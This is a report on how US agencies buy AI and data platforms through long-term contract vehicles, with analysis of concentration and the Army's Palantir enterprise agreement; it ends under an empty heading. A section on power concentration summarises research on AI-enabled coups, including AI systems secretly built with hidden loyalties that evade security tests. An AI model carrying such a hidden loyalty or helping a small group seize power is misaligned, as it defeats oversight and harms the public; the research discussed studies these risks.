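# Government purchasing of AI and data platforms through long-term contracts, and who gets access to frontier AI as a result

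## How governments buy software and AI

Governments buy most of their software from private companies, and they have begun to buy artificial intelligence the same way. In a textbook purchase, an agency describes what it needs, companies compete, and one wins a contract for that job. Agencies still buy this way, but for data platforms and the most capable AI models they increasingly use contract vehicles. A contract vehicle is a standing agreement that fixes terms and prices in advance, and agencies later place individual orders under it. It can run for ten years, cover a whole department or the whole government, and have a headline value in the billions of dollars.

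Some observers fear that government purchasing on this scale concentrates advanced AI in the hands of the state and a few large vendors. The degree of concentration depends partly on purchasing procedures, especially when suppliers have to compete and how much money a supplier can receive after winning a single competition. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, whose purchasing rules are detailed and public.

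### The competition rule and its exceptions

US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a common rule book maintained by the FAR Council, a group of senior procurement officials. In 2025 the Council began to rewrite all of it under an executive order. It posted model text for each part, which agencies adopted as a temporary "deviation" from the old regulation while formal rulemaking continued. In June 2026 the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced the first batch of formal proposals. That batch included the part on competition, with comments due by 23 July, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms inside government. The law firm Wiley Rein reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that by late September virtually every agency had adopted the model text and the Council had opened eight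 of twelve planned rulemakings, with no date for final rules.

The default survives the rewrite, because it comes from statute. Under Part 6 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* text, contracting officers (the officials with power to sign for the government) must obtain "full and open competition", which means that any responsible supplier may make an offer. There are seven exceptions:

- Only one responsible source can supply what the agency needs, and nothing else will do.
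- The need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the government. Such a contract normally lasts a year at most.
- The agency has to keep a particular supplier or research capability in being, or needs an expert for a legal dispute.
- An international agreement dictates the source.
- A statute authorises or requires the purchase from a specified source.
- Open competition would disclose needs that national security requires the agency to keep secret.
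- The head of the agency decides that competition is against the public interest, and tells Congress at least 30 days before the award.

A sole-source award, meaning a contract that one supplier receives without competition, normally needs a written justification. Poor planning and concern about available funds are not valid reasons for skipping competition. The contracting officer must show why an exception applies, describe the market research, determine that the price is fair, and state what the agency may do to remove barriers to competition before it buys the same thing again. The officer can approve a justification alone for awards up to $900,000. Larger awards need approval from higher in the agency, and those above $90 million ($150 million at the Pentagon) need approval from the senior procurement executive. The agency must usually publish the justification within 14 days of the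 award, unless publication would create a security risk.

Under the first exception, an agency may treat a follow-on contract for a major system or highly specialised equipment as available from only one source if switching suppliers would duplicate costs that competition is unlikely to recover, or would cause unacceptable delay. The Pentagon may apply the same reasoning to highly specialised services. It is debatable whether a commercial data platform fits these categories. If it does, an agency can lawfully use its past spending on one supplier as a reason to skip the next competition. But the regulation also lets an agency head exclude a supplier from a competition to establish or maintain an alternative source.

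Part 6 generally does not apply to orders under a contract vehicle that an agency set up properly, or to options whose prices the agency evaluated in the original competition. This explains much of the appeal of vehicles, because agencies follow the full rule when they create one but do most of the spending under lighter rules.

### Standing agreements and the orders under them

The basic form is the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, or IDIQ. An agency uses it when it knows what kind of goods or services it will need but not how much or when. The agency and the supplier agree on terms, a minimum, a maximum and an ordering period. The agency then places task orders for services, or delivery orders for goods, as needs arise. Each order must stay within the contract's scope, ordering period and maximum, according to the *Contracting Cone*, the Defense Acquisition University's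 guide for Pentagon buyers.

The FAR sets a preference for awarding the same IDIQ to several suppliers. Each holder then gets a "fair opportunity" to be considered for every order above a small value. This process is simpler than a full competition. The contracting officer has broad discretion over how to run it, need not score the offers, and may skip it when the need is urgent, when only one holder can do the work, or when the order is a logical follow-on to one that the holders had a chance to compete for. Losing firms can protest an order of any size on the grounds that it exceeds the IDIQ's scope, period or maximum value. They can protest on other grounds only if the order exceeds $10 million at a civilian agency or $35 million at the Pentagon.

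An agency can also give an entire IDIQ to one supplier, which then faces no competition for the orders. For contracts above $150 million, the agency head must first find in writing that one of four grounds applies. One is that the contract offers products at firm, pre-set unit prices. Software licences from a price list seem to meet that test fairly easily, so the safeguard is probably weaker for commercial software than one might expect from the dollar figure.

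The Multiple Award Schedule, which the regulations call the Federal Supply Schedule, works more like a catalogue. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, signs contracts with many commercial suppliers and judges their prices fair and reasonable. Other agencies then order from them. For a large order, the buyer posts a request on GSA's online system or sends it to enough suppliers to expect three quotations. For a smaller fixed-price subscription, the buyer need only compare three catalogues. GSA's *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule* states that these steps meet the requirements of the Competition in Contracting Act, the statute behind the default rule. They can do so even when the agency has settled on one manufacturer's product, provided it documents why that product is essential. Three resellers may then compete to supply the same software,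 which puts pressure on their margins but does not affect which product the agency buys.

An agency with a repeated need can set up a blanket purchase agreement, which works like a charge account, under the contracts of one or more Schedule suppliers. The agency and the suppliers agree on an ordering period, discounts and a list of authorised buyers, and the agency then places orders as needed. It must review the agreement every year, or before extending it, and determine in writing whether it is still the best value and whether a better discount is available. Since the FAR rewrite, a single-supplier agreement worth more than $100 million no longer needs approval from the head of the contracting activity, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*.

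An enterprise agreement covers a whole organisation's purchases of one supplier's products, usually with volume discounts, and can take different legal forms. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR uses a broader term, "enterprise software agreement", which *208.7401 Definitions* applies to any agreement or contract for designated commercial software or related services. *Subpart 208.74 Enterprise Software Agreements* directs military buyers to meet their commercial software needs through a department-wide initiative that promotes such agreements. In 2026, for example, the Navy made Dell's federal arm the only holder of a blanket purchase agreement for Microsoft licences and cloud subscriptions worth up to $9.69 billion, according to GovConWire's *Dell Lands $9.7B Navy ESA II BPA Under DOW Enterprise Software Initiative*.

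Civilian purchasing is moving the same way. GSA now negotiates government-wide software agreements directly with suppliers under its OneGov programme, and its *OneGov IT* presents the government as "one buyer" in place of hundreds of separate agency contracts. Part 8 of the *FAR Overhaul* text could strengthen these agreements. It requires agencies to buy from an existing government-wide contract if the White House's procurement policy office has designated it for "required use", unless a senior contracting official grants an exception. Agencies only have to consider other government-wide contracts. The policy office had not yet created the required-use class of contract when the Council posted *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* (2025).

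### Ceiling, minimum guarantee and obligation

Headlines about these deals nearly always give the ceiling, which is the most that agencies may spend under the contract. The obligation is the amount the government has legally committed to pay through an order, and it can be far below the ceiling.

Suppose a department signs a ten-year IDIQ contract with one software company, with a $1 billion ceiling and a $2 million minimum guarantee. Over the decade, the department places three orders.

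| Moment | New obligation | Total obligated | Ceiling left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, with a first order for $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $998 million |
| Year 2: second order, a year of licences | $30 million | $32 million | $968 million |
| Year 4: third order, one year at $50 million plus two optional years at the same price | $50 million | $82 million | $918 million |
| Year 10: the vehicle expires with both options unused | None | $82 million | Lapses |

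At signing, the department is committed to buying only $2 million worth of software from the company. The guarantee must be more than a token sum, or the contract would not bind the government, but it should not exceed what the agency is fairly certain to order. Army rule *5116.504* requires Army contracting officers to place an order covering the minimum when they award the contract, which in a case like this uses up the guarantee on the first day. If the department never ordered again, the company would have sold $2 million of software under what is called a billion-dollar contract.

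The third order has a smaller version of the same gap. Its potential value is $150 million, but the department owes only $50 million when it places the order. It would owe another $50 million for each of the two options it took up. The optional years bind only the company, which has to hold its price. The department pays as the company delivers.

The $10 billion attached to the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, a data-platform company, is a ceiling in this sense. The U.S. Army (2025) described it as a maximum that carried no specific obligation. In the invented case, the government could order up to another $918 million from the same company after year four without a new competition. So although a ceiling is a poor measure of spending, it indicates fairly well how much business one award can exempt from competition.

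### From prototype to production

Other transaction agreements are exempt from most of these rules. Congress created them for work with companies that might avoid ordinary government contracting, and the Pentagon used them for its 2025 prototype awards to frontier AI developers. The Pentagon's authority to use them for prototypes comes from section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, whose full text appears in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*.

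"Prototype" has a wide meaning here. It includes a pilot or a novel use of commercial technology for defence purposes, so a trial of an existing AI model can qualify. The project must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- A company that does not usually work for the Pentagon, or a nonprofit research institution, plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or companies of that kind.
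- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The senior procurement executive finds exceptional circumstances.

Officials must use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable" (GovInfo), which is a weaker requirement than full and open competition. A prototype expected to cost more than $100 million needs a written finding from a senior official, and one above $500 million also needs 30 days' notice to the congressional defence committees.

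Unusually, the Pentagon may then give the participants a follow-on contract, without further competition, to produce, sustain or expand the use of what they built. It can do this only if it originally chose the participants competitively and judges that they completed the prototype successfully. For a follow-on worth more than $100 million, a senior official must find that this route is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress at the time, rather than in advance as for the biggest prototypes.

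The section does not tie the size of the production contract to the size of the trial, so a contest over a $5 million pilot could decide who receives hundreds of millions of dollars later. A company that sat out a small pilot might not have known that a much larger contract could follow, because the original request for proposals need not have mentioned production. The arrangement is defensible because the military gets to test a product before it commits, and a newcomer that proves itself does not have to compete again. The follow-on is also optional, and the Pentagon can hold a new competition instead. But the contest takes place early, when officials know least about how the products perform in use.

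### Model, platform and cloud

An "AI contract" may cover a frontier model, a data platform or cloud services. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. It can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks, but it has no access to an agency's records until other software supplies them. A data platform provides all or much of that software. It combines an organisation's separate data sources so that analysis tools and AI models can use them together. The cloud is the rented computers, storage and networks that host both the model and the data platform.

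An army supply office might want to know which trucks will need new parts next month. A data platform matches repair logs, stock lists and unit locations to give each truck a single record. An AI model then reads the relevant records and drafts an answer in plain English. Both run on a cloud provider's servers. The platform, the model and the servers may come from three different companies, each with its own contract and way of charging.

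Agencies can also buy the layers together. GSA's purchasing guide *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the guide's term for AI) lists products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI alongside general cloud contracts. It also says agencies may already have AI through existing tools or cloud platforms. An agency can therefore get a model through a contract signed for another purpose, and a count of direct awards to AI developers won't include it. GSA also warns that usage charges can grow quickly without limits and monitoring. If the contract has a high spending ceiling, the agency can cover those charges by placing more orders.

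### Security approvals

An agency needs more than a licence to use a product. Cloud services, through which most frontier models reach their users, first need two approvals. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the service against common security standards, so that each agency does not have to assess it from scratch. An agency official then grants an authority to operate, accepting the risk of running that system with the agency's data.

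Even people in the trade confused the two, because both were called "authorization". FedRAMP now calls its own approval a certification, and it has replaced its Low, Moderate and High levels with four classes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class A is a new transitional class for providers that plan to go higher, B and C correspond to the old Low and Moderate levels, and D replaces High. FedScoop reported that the new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

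These approvals have long favoured established suppliers. Under the older route, Rev5, FedRAMP acknowledges that a company typically had to build a separate government version of its product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. A newer route, 20x, is easier to start. A company can apply for Class A with a standard commercial security audit, and once it has a federal customer it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or above, according to FedRAMP (2026). Under the timetable in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), applications opened on 3 August 2026 for Class A and on 31 August for Classes B and C. FedRAMP still recommends the more demanding Rev5 route for Class D. GSA advises agencies to reuse another agency's authority to operate where one exists, which saves money but also makes it easier for suppliers that already have a federal customer to win more.

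The Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and level 5 covers more sensitive information of that kind, along with unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and top-secret work falls outside the scale. The Pentagon approves a service for the particular environment it runs in, so a model cleared at level 4 on a commercial cloud is not cleared for a secret network, even if the model is identical. A developer without approved secret-level servers has to run its model on those of a cloud company or platform supplier.

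## What it means for frontier capability to be concentrated

The fear that large, long-running contracts concentrate frontier AI rests partly on the claim that they make access more unequal than shorter, separately competed contracts would. Frontier models would come from a handful of companies even if no government bought any, because few companies can afford to train them. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, the computing power required had already left just five companies in control of the leading general-purpose models. The fact that an agency has few suppliers to choose from is therefore weak evidence that its contracts made access more unequal.

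"Capability" is also ambiguous. An agency can have a licence for a model without having its newest version, any useful data connected to it, or a say in what staff may do with it.

### Licence, version, data and terms

The right to use a model is the easiest of these to count. GenAI.mil, the portal that gives Pentagon staff commercial AI models for unclassified work, had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, puts its workforce at three million, so more than four in ten had used the portal. But that count includes people who tried it once as well as those who work with it all day.

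The natural measure of access to the best version is the delay between a model's public release and its approval for government use. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Some suppliers are already much faster on less sensitive systems. According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government*, new Claude models typically reach government customers within two days of their commercial launch. Classified networks are slower, though newer suppliers say that approval for secret and top-secret work now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. With an 18-month delay, intelligence analysts would be working with a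 much older model than ordinary subscribers can use.

In all these cases the state gets the model after the public does. The measure fails when a developer supplies a model to the government and never releases it publicly, because there is no release date to count from. It can also hide differences in how well the same model performs. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models "at various reasoning levels", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). An agency limited to the lower levels would probably get weaker answers.

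Integration, meaning the connections between a model and an agency's data, networks and procedures, is harder to measure and may matter more. The public can buy the same model as the Pentagon, but not the records of two decades of military and intelligence operations, which Hegseth's memo lists among America's advantages. Researchers could count the data sources connected to a system or estimate the cost of rebuilding those connections with another supplier, but neither figure is routinely public, so they tend to use spending instead. Spending is a poor substitute because two agencies can pay the same licence fee even if one could move its data in a month and the other would need years.

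The last element is the power to set terms of use. A vendor can forbid certain uses in its policies, and a government can refuse to buy on those terms. Hegseth's memo requires "any lawful use" language in all Pentagon contracts for AI services. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*, recount how Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons, after which Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. No index measures this power. The best evidence is the contract, especially its terms on who may change the usage policy and who can suspend the service, though even a full contract doesn't show which side would back down in a dispute.

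### Who has more than whom

Any of these four things can be unequal between several pairs of groups, and each pair needs its own measure.

| Comparison | What concentration would look like | Possible measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and public | Agencies use models that nobody else can buy | Gap between public release and government approval | Data and computing power that only the state has |
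| Large and small agencies | Big departments get newer models or better prices | Obligations per employee, or price per user | AI that arrives inside software an agency already has |
| Large and small vendors | A few companies receive most of the money or usage | Shares of obligations, or a concentration index | Money that a contractor passes on to its own suppliers |
| United States and its allies | American agencies get a model earlier or on better terms | Difference in approval dates | An ally's dependence on an American supplier for a model it already has |

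The same agreement can make access more equal among agencies and widen the gap between vendors. A government-wide discount, for example, might let an agency with 300 staff use the same model as the Pentagon while sending more business to a vendor that was already large.

Spending shares are the usual evidence of concentration among agencies and vendors, but they are easy to misread. Denford and colleagues collected federal contracts whose descriptions mentioned AI. In the batch from September 2023 to March 2026, they found $7.2 billion in obligations and $91.8 billion in potential value, most of which agencies may never spend. The Pentagon accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. It had about ten times as many AI contracts as HHS, the next-largest buyer by number of contracts, but more than 650 times the potential value, so the size of its lead depends heavily on which measure one uses.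 A keyword search also misses models that agencies buy through general cloud contracts.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise suppliers' shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of a market. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. The shares below are invented and represent each supplier's part of an agency's total use of AI models.

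| Suppliers' shares of usage | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier with 100% | 100² | 10,000 |
| 70%, 20% and 10% | 4,900 + 400 + 100 | 5,400 |
| Five with 20% each | 5 × 400 | 2,000 |
| Eight with 12.5% each | 8 × 156.25 | 1,250 |

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the US guidelines for assessing mergers, classes a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Six suppliers with equal shares give an index of 1,667, and five give 2,000. If only five companies can train frontier models, the index for those models can't fall below 2,000 however fairly agencies buy. Comparing government usage with commercial usage is a more useful test. Suppose private firms divided their use 40, 30, 20 and 10% among four suppliers, for an index of 3,000, while the index for government use was 5,400. The difference would suggest that something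 about government was adding to concentration, though the cause could be security requirements rather than the contracts.

The result also depends on whether one counts approvals or usage. Claude had been one of the only models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had made agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on those networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). If the eight had equal shares, the index would be only 1,250. But they include cloud and chip companies as well as model developers, so they don't all compete for the same work, and staff may prefer one model to the rest. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives. If one supplier had 70% of usage, the index would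 be at least 4,900, however many others were approved.

A second problem is that AI comes in layers, and one company's model can run on another company's platform. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that the military has had access to Claude through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. If the three models with shares of 70, 20 and 10% all ran on one company's data platform, the index would be 5,400 for models and 10,000 for platforms. The model figure alone would understate the agency's exposure to a single company.

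Concentration can also look high or low depending on how the market is defined. *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in fiscal 2025 Palantir won 40% of the Pentagon's unclassified spending through "commercial solutions openings", a simplified method for buying innovative commercial technology. That share alone adds 1,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but it amounted to only $27 million. Toh and Ayoub put Palantir's total defence revenue that year at $903 million and Lockheed Martin's at $76 billion, so Palantir has a very small share of the market for all military goods and services.

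Finally, the index measures concentration at one point in time, not how easily an agency could switch suppliers. An agency that uses one model scores 10,000 even if it could replace that model next month. An agency tied for a decade to five suppliers, each doing a different job, may score only 2,000 and yet may well be worse off.

### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely set out the whole chain of reasoning, but it runs roughly as follows:

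1. Long contract vehicles favour incumbents, because early winners receive later orders with little fresh competition.
2. Incumbency creates dependence, as the agency connects its data, trains its staff and builds its procedures around one product.
3. Dependence gives the vendor or the state control over who can use the technology and how.
4. Others therefore get less, whether they are smaller agencies, rival vendors, allied governments or the public.

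Some evidence suggests that incumbents do well. Agencies can buy information technology through Alliant, a contract run by GSA. Bloomberg Government's *Legacy IT Vendors Command Spots on New GSA Alliant 3 Contract* (2026) reports that 23 of the first 43 companies named to the new version had held places on the previous one, and that those 23 had received 92.5% of the spending under it since fiscal 2018. They may have kept their places because they were good at the work, and 20 other companies also got in. On dependence, GAO, Congress's audit office, lists obtaining data rights and increasing competition among the long-standing difficulties that also affect AI purchases.

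The step about control covers two different situations. A vendor gains leverage over an agency that can't easily replace it, and the state gains leverage over a vendor that can't easily do without government money or approval. Both can be true at once, but each needs its own evidence. The state can also gain power over its citizens while losing power to its suppliers. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on threats to civilian control, AI raises the state's capacity while making those in charge dependent on the companies that provide the technology.

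The argument's last step is the weakest. Unlike a tank, which only one buyer can have, software remains available to everyone else after the Army buys a million licences. Others get less only if something else also happens, such as the developer reserving a model for government customers, scarce computing power going to those customers first, rival vendors leaving the market, or the incumbent raising its prices once customers can't leave. Each of these is possible, but each needs its own evidence. Without it, the argument establishes only that an agency depends on its supplier, which is a real problem for the agency but a smaller claim than critics want to make.

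### Defence-industry critics

Toh and Ayoub, who make the most detailed case about vendors, found that much of the Pentagon's AI spending so far had gone to a few technology firms, and that these firms can profit even when a start-up wins the contract. For example, Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and Shield AI, which makes drone software, both rely on Palantir for key components. Median annual growth in defence revenue between fiscal 2016 and 2025 was 54% for Palantir and 143% for Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. Toh and Ayoub worry that the military may be replacing one form of market concentration with another, but say it is not yet clear whether the new deals will produce real competition.

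Concentration also raises concerns about political influence. Ayoub told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that leading AI companies had helped shape national security policy by presenting heavy regulation as a security liability. Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying in 2025, about double its 2020 figure but well below Lockheed Martin's $11.7 million. If suppliers help write the rules for buying and testing their own products, they have some power over terms of use that market share doesn't measure.

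Broader spending figures partly support the critics. Pentagon spending with companies that received at least 90% of their money without competition rose by 57% in fiscal 2025, to $97 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026). But there were 7,294 such companies, so avoiding competition doesn't necessarily concentrate spending. Open competitions can also concentrate it. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026) is more relevant, though it covers purchases of every kind. It reports that companies with less than $50 million a year in federal contracts received $124 billion out of $810 billion in fiscal 2025, 6% less than the year before.

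### Power concentration and coups

Other researchers study what a small group could do with exclusive control of very advanced AI. The best-known account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that security tests fail to detect. Or a few officials or executives could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy and cyberattack. Among other remedies, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

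*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the concern to relations between countries, where a state or company might make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by securing scarce minerals or rewriting regulations in its favour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers at an AI developer have unrestricted use of the company's next model before anyone else, and gradually use it to consolidate power. Government purchasing isn't the cause in this scenario and might reduce the danger, since a state with access to comparable models would be harder for a company to overpower.

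These scenarios mostly depend on systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials without their cooperation, and a licence for a commercial model provides much less than that. Current contracts matter mainly because they may settle how many suppliers a government has, and who can refuse an order, before such systems arrive. Having several suppliers offers less protection if they share a weak point. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* compares the problem to dividing an army into rival forces so that no single commander can seize power. The computing equivalent works only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Three models hosted on the same company's cloud would probably not meet that condition.

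The same paper notes that democracies now erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. For AI procurement, this makes ordinary oversight of lawful uses at least as important as preventing a sudden seizure of power.

Concentration does not lead to disaster by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that anyone who claims it does has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Wider access has its own dangers, because powerful capabilities may be harder to monitor when many people have them.

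### The case for pooled buying

One argument for large agreements is that they can lower prices. A buyer that represents the whole government can ask for a discount that a small agency couldn't get alone, and the supplier saves the cost of negotiating hundreds of contracts. Nextgov describes OneGov as offering technology at temporary discounted rates, so agencies may pay more in the end if they can't leave when the price rises. Even so, small agencies probably gain the most from pooled buying, because they have the least bargaining power and the fewest staff to negotiate contracts or check security.

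Governments also buy AI that is on open sale. For example, OpenAI offered agencies the GPT-5.6 models as part of ChatGPT Enterprise, a product for organisations in general. Agencies gain no exclusive right to such products, and usually receive them later than private customers because of security approval. As long as this remains the normal pattern, government purchasing gives the state more AI without reducing the public's access.

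Some researchers see a healthier market than the critics do. Brookings' earlier *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* found a highly fragmented market in which most vendors were small firms with a single contract. By 2026 Denford and colleagues found that large vendors dominated the market by total value. But they took the fact that 87% of firms still held only one or two contracts as a sign of "a healthy and still evolving market". The disagreement with Toh and Ayoub is mostly about whether to count firms or dollars. For frontier capability, the number of firms is less reassuring, because many small contractors could be building on the same few models.

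The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, wanted the Pentagon to encourage competition but warned against creating it artificially, since the purpose is to get the best equipment from a reliable industry at a reasonable price. An agency that divided its orders equally among a strong model and seven weaker ones would lower its concentration index to 1,250 but have worse tools. This is a fair point against treating the index as a target, but it is less persuasive over ten years, because the agency can't know which company will have the best model in 2036.

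The Pentagon's stated policy is to avoid depending on a single supplier. Hegseth's memo favours competition over central planning and requires modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. Agencies that consistently followed this policy could sign long contracts and still change suppliers.

### From 51 prime contractors to five

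The concentration of frontier AI is usually compared with that of the American weapons industry. *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026), for example, likens the position of AI developers to the consolidation that followed a 1993 Pentagon dinner known as the "Last Supper". According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which contract directly with the government and manage the other suppliers, fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. The same report shows that between 1990 and 2020 the number of American suppliers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to three, and of satellites from eight to four.

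The department gave several reasons. Companies merged more when defence budgets shrank. Deals averaged $10–11 billion a year in downturns, compared with $4.5 billion a year in the nine years of growth after the September 2001 attacks. Cheap credit also made acquisitions easier. New weapons programmes were rare and lasted for years, so a losing bidder often couldn't afford to keep its engineers until the next one.

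Little of this matches the market for AI models. Federal AI spending is growing fast, and developers release new models every few months, so a company that loses one contract doesn't have to wait a decade for another chance. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, but AI developers also sell to businesses and the public and can survive without Pentagon contracts. There are few frontier developers mainly because training is expensive, and government purchasing contributed little to the concentration.

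The weapons industry also offers only weak evidence that consolidation raises prices. The Pentagon reported that studies had found no strong correlation between consolidation and higher programme prices, although it expected other harms, such as weaker innovation and fragile supply chains. Over the ten years to 2021, companies still competed for 50–60% of the Pentagon's contract dollars and about 90% of its contract actions, but for only 15–40% of the dollars for major weapons and equipment.

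The comparison works better for data platforms. The department warned that its growing use of commercial technology could tie it to particular vendors, even though it buys most of that technology competitively. A company that sells a commercial product normally keeps the technical details and rights that a rival would need to maintain or upgrade it. If the product is part of a larger system, the company can gain influence over the upkeep of the whole system. A data platform that joins an army's records together is in much the same position, and the army may find the platform harder to replace than any of the models that run on it.

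## Enterprise agreements with one data-platform supplier

On 31 July 2025 the US Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir. The Army and the rest of the Pentagon can use it to buy up to $10 billion of the company's software over a period of up to ten years. The Army explained its reasons at length, and enough of the spending is public to show who has used the agreement and for what.

### One contract in place of 75

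Army offices had been getting Palantir's products through 75 separate contracts. Palantir was the prime contractor on 15 of them and a subcontractor on the other 60, where another company supplied its software as part of a larger job. Program offices negotiated and renewed many of these deals independently, on varying terms. In a notice before the award, the U.S. Army said a single team would manage one contract, and offices across the service would place their own orders under it. Common terms would also give the Army consistent rights over its data.

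The 60 subcontracts explain why reseller fees disappear. A prime contractor that buys a licence on the Army's behalf normally adds a handling charge. If the licence costs $1 million and the charge is 8% (an invented rate), the Army saves $80,000 by buying direct. But the charge may also have covered installing the software or connecting it to other systems, and someone still has to do that work.

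The discounts depend on volume. Suppose a licence costs $1,000 a year for each of the first 5,000 users and $800 for each user after that (also invented figures). An office with 200 staff would pay $1,000 per user on its own, but only $800 if the rest of the Army had already passed the threshold. A rival charging $900 would have won that office's business before the agreement but would lose it afterwards. The discount saves the Army money and gives each office a reason to choose the supplier the others already use.

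In Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal*, Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, compared the Army's new Palantir contract to an à la carte menu. The contract prices products separately from services, with unit prices for different quantities, and each office orders what it needs. Previously, the Army might ask for a whole capability in one line of a contract and pay for tools it didn't use. The Army must now spend only a minimum guarantee, which Moyer did not disclose. She said the Army could "come off it without any repercussions" if a better competitor appeared.

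The Army also promised to reassess the arrangement every 18 to 24 months, which puts the first review between January and July 2027. It said the agreement would not replace competition on any future programme, but it did not open the agreement itself to competition. HigherGov, which republishes federal contract records, lists it as a sole-source award with one bid, on the ground that only one company could meet the need. A single order can be worth up to $1 billion.

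The Army's stated reason was that only Palantir could directly provide its full suite of products while holding security approvals at every relevant impact level. The claim about the full suite is close to true by definition, since any manufacturer is the only direct source of its own full range. The approvals are a more substantial reason. The Army did not address in the notice whether other companies' products could do the same jobs. It said instead that Palantir had won the earlier contracts through rigorous competition. That is relevant, but those competitions were for individual projects, not for a ten-year agreement covering the company's full range. Four months before the deal, the Army had cancelled a planned $10 billion competition for software development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

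### What the Pentagon has ordered

By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had placed 20 orders and obligated $414.1 million, according to Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS*. The smallest was for $86,000. Federal spending data republished by Voidly (2026) show that several orders then grew and that new ones followed. Adding these to the earlier total gives at least $529 million by the end of March 2026. Some of the orders were:

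| What the order covers | Obligated | Date of order or latest change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System, for the Pentagon's AI office | $270.1 million | March 2026 | Voidly |
| Army Vantage, a data analytics platform | $68.9 million | February 2026 | Voidly |
| First order, placed on the day of the award | $52 million | July 2025 | Federal Compass |
| "Unified Universe of Transactions", for the whole department | $45.2 million | February 2026 | Voidly |
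| Nine-month order from the Army's Redstone contracting office | $4.5 million | March 2026 | HigherGov |
| Trial licences for the finance staff of the Defense Information Systems Agency | $2 million | September 2025 | HigherGov, Federal Compass |

Orders had reached about 5% of the ceiling after about 7% of the ten years had passed. At the same pace, they would reach roughly $8 billion by 2035. Much of this business already existed. Army Vantage, which staff use for troop readiness, logistics, recruiting and finance, already had a four-year contract with a $618.9 million ceiling eight months before the consolidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024).

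The smaller orders show more clearly how a contract vehicle spreads a product. The Army's intelligence school at Fort Huachuca paid to work the service's Palantir-supplied intelligence platform into 13 of its courses, according to HigherGov, so new analysts will train on it. The Navy used the Army's agreement to buy Palantir licences. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, could try Palantir's software by placing an order under existing terms. To try a rival's product, it would have needed a different contract, unless that rival also had a vehicle.

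### How the platform works

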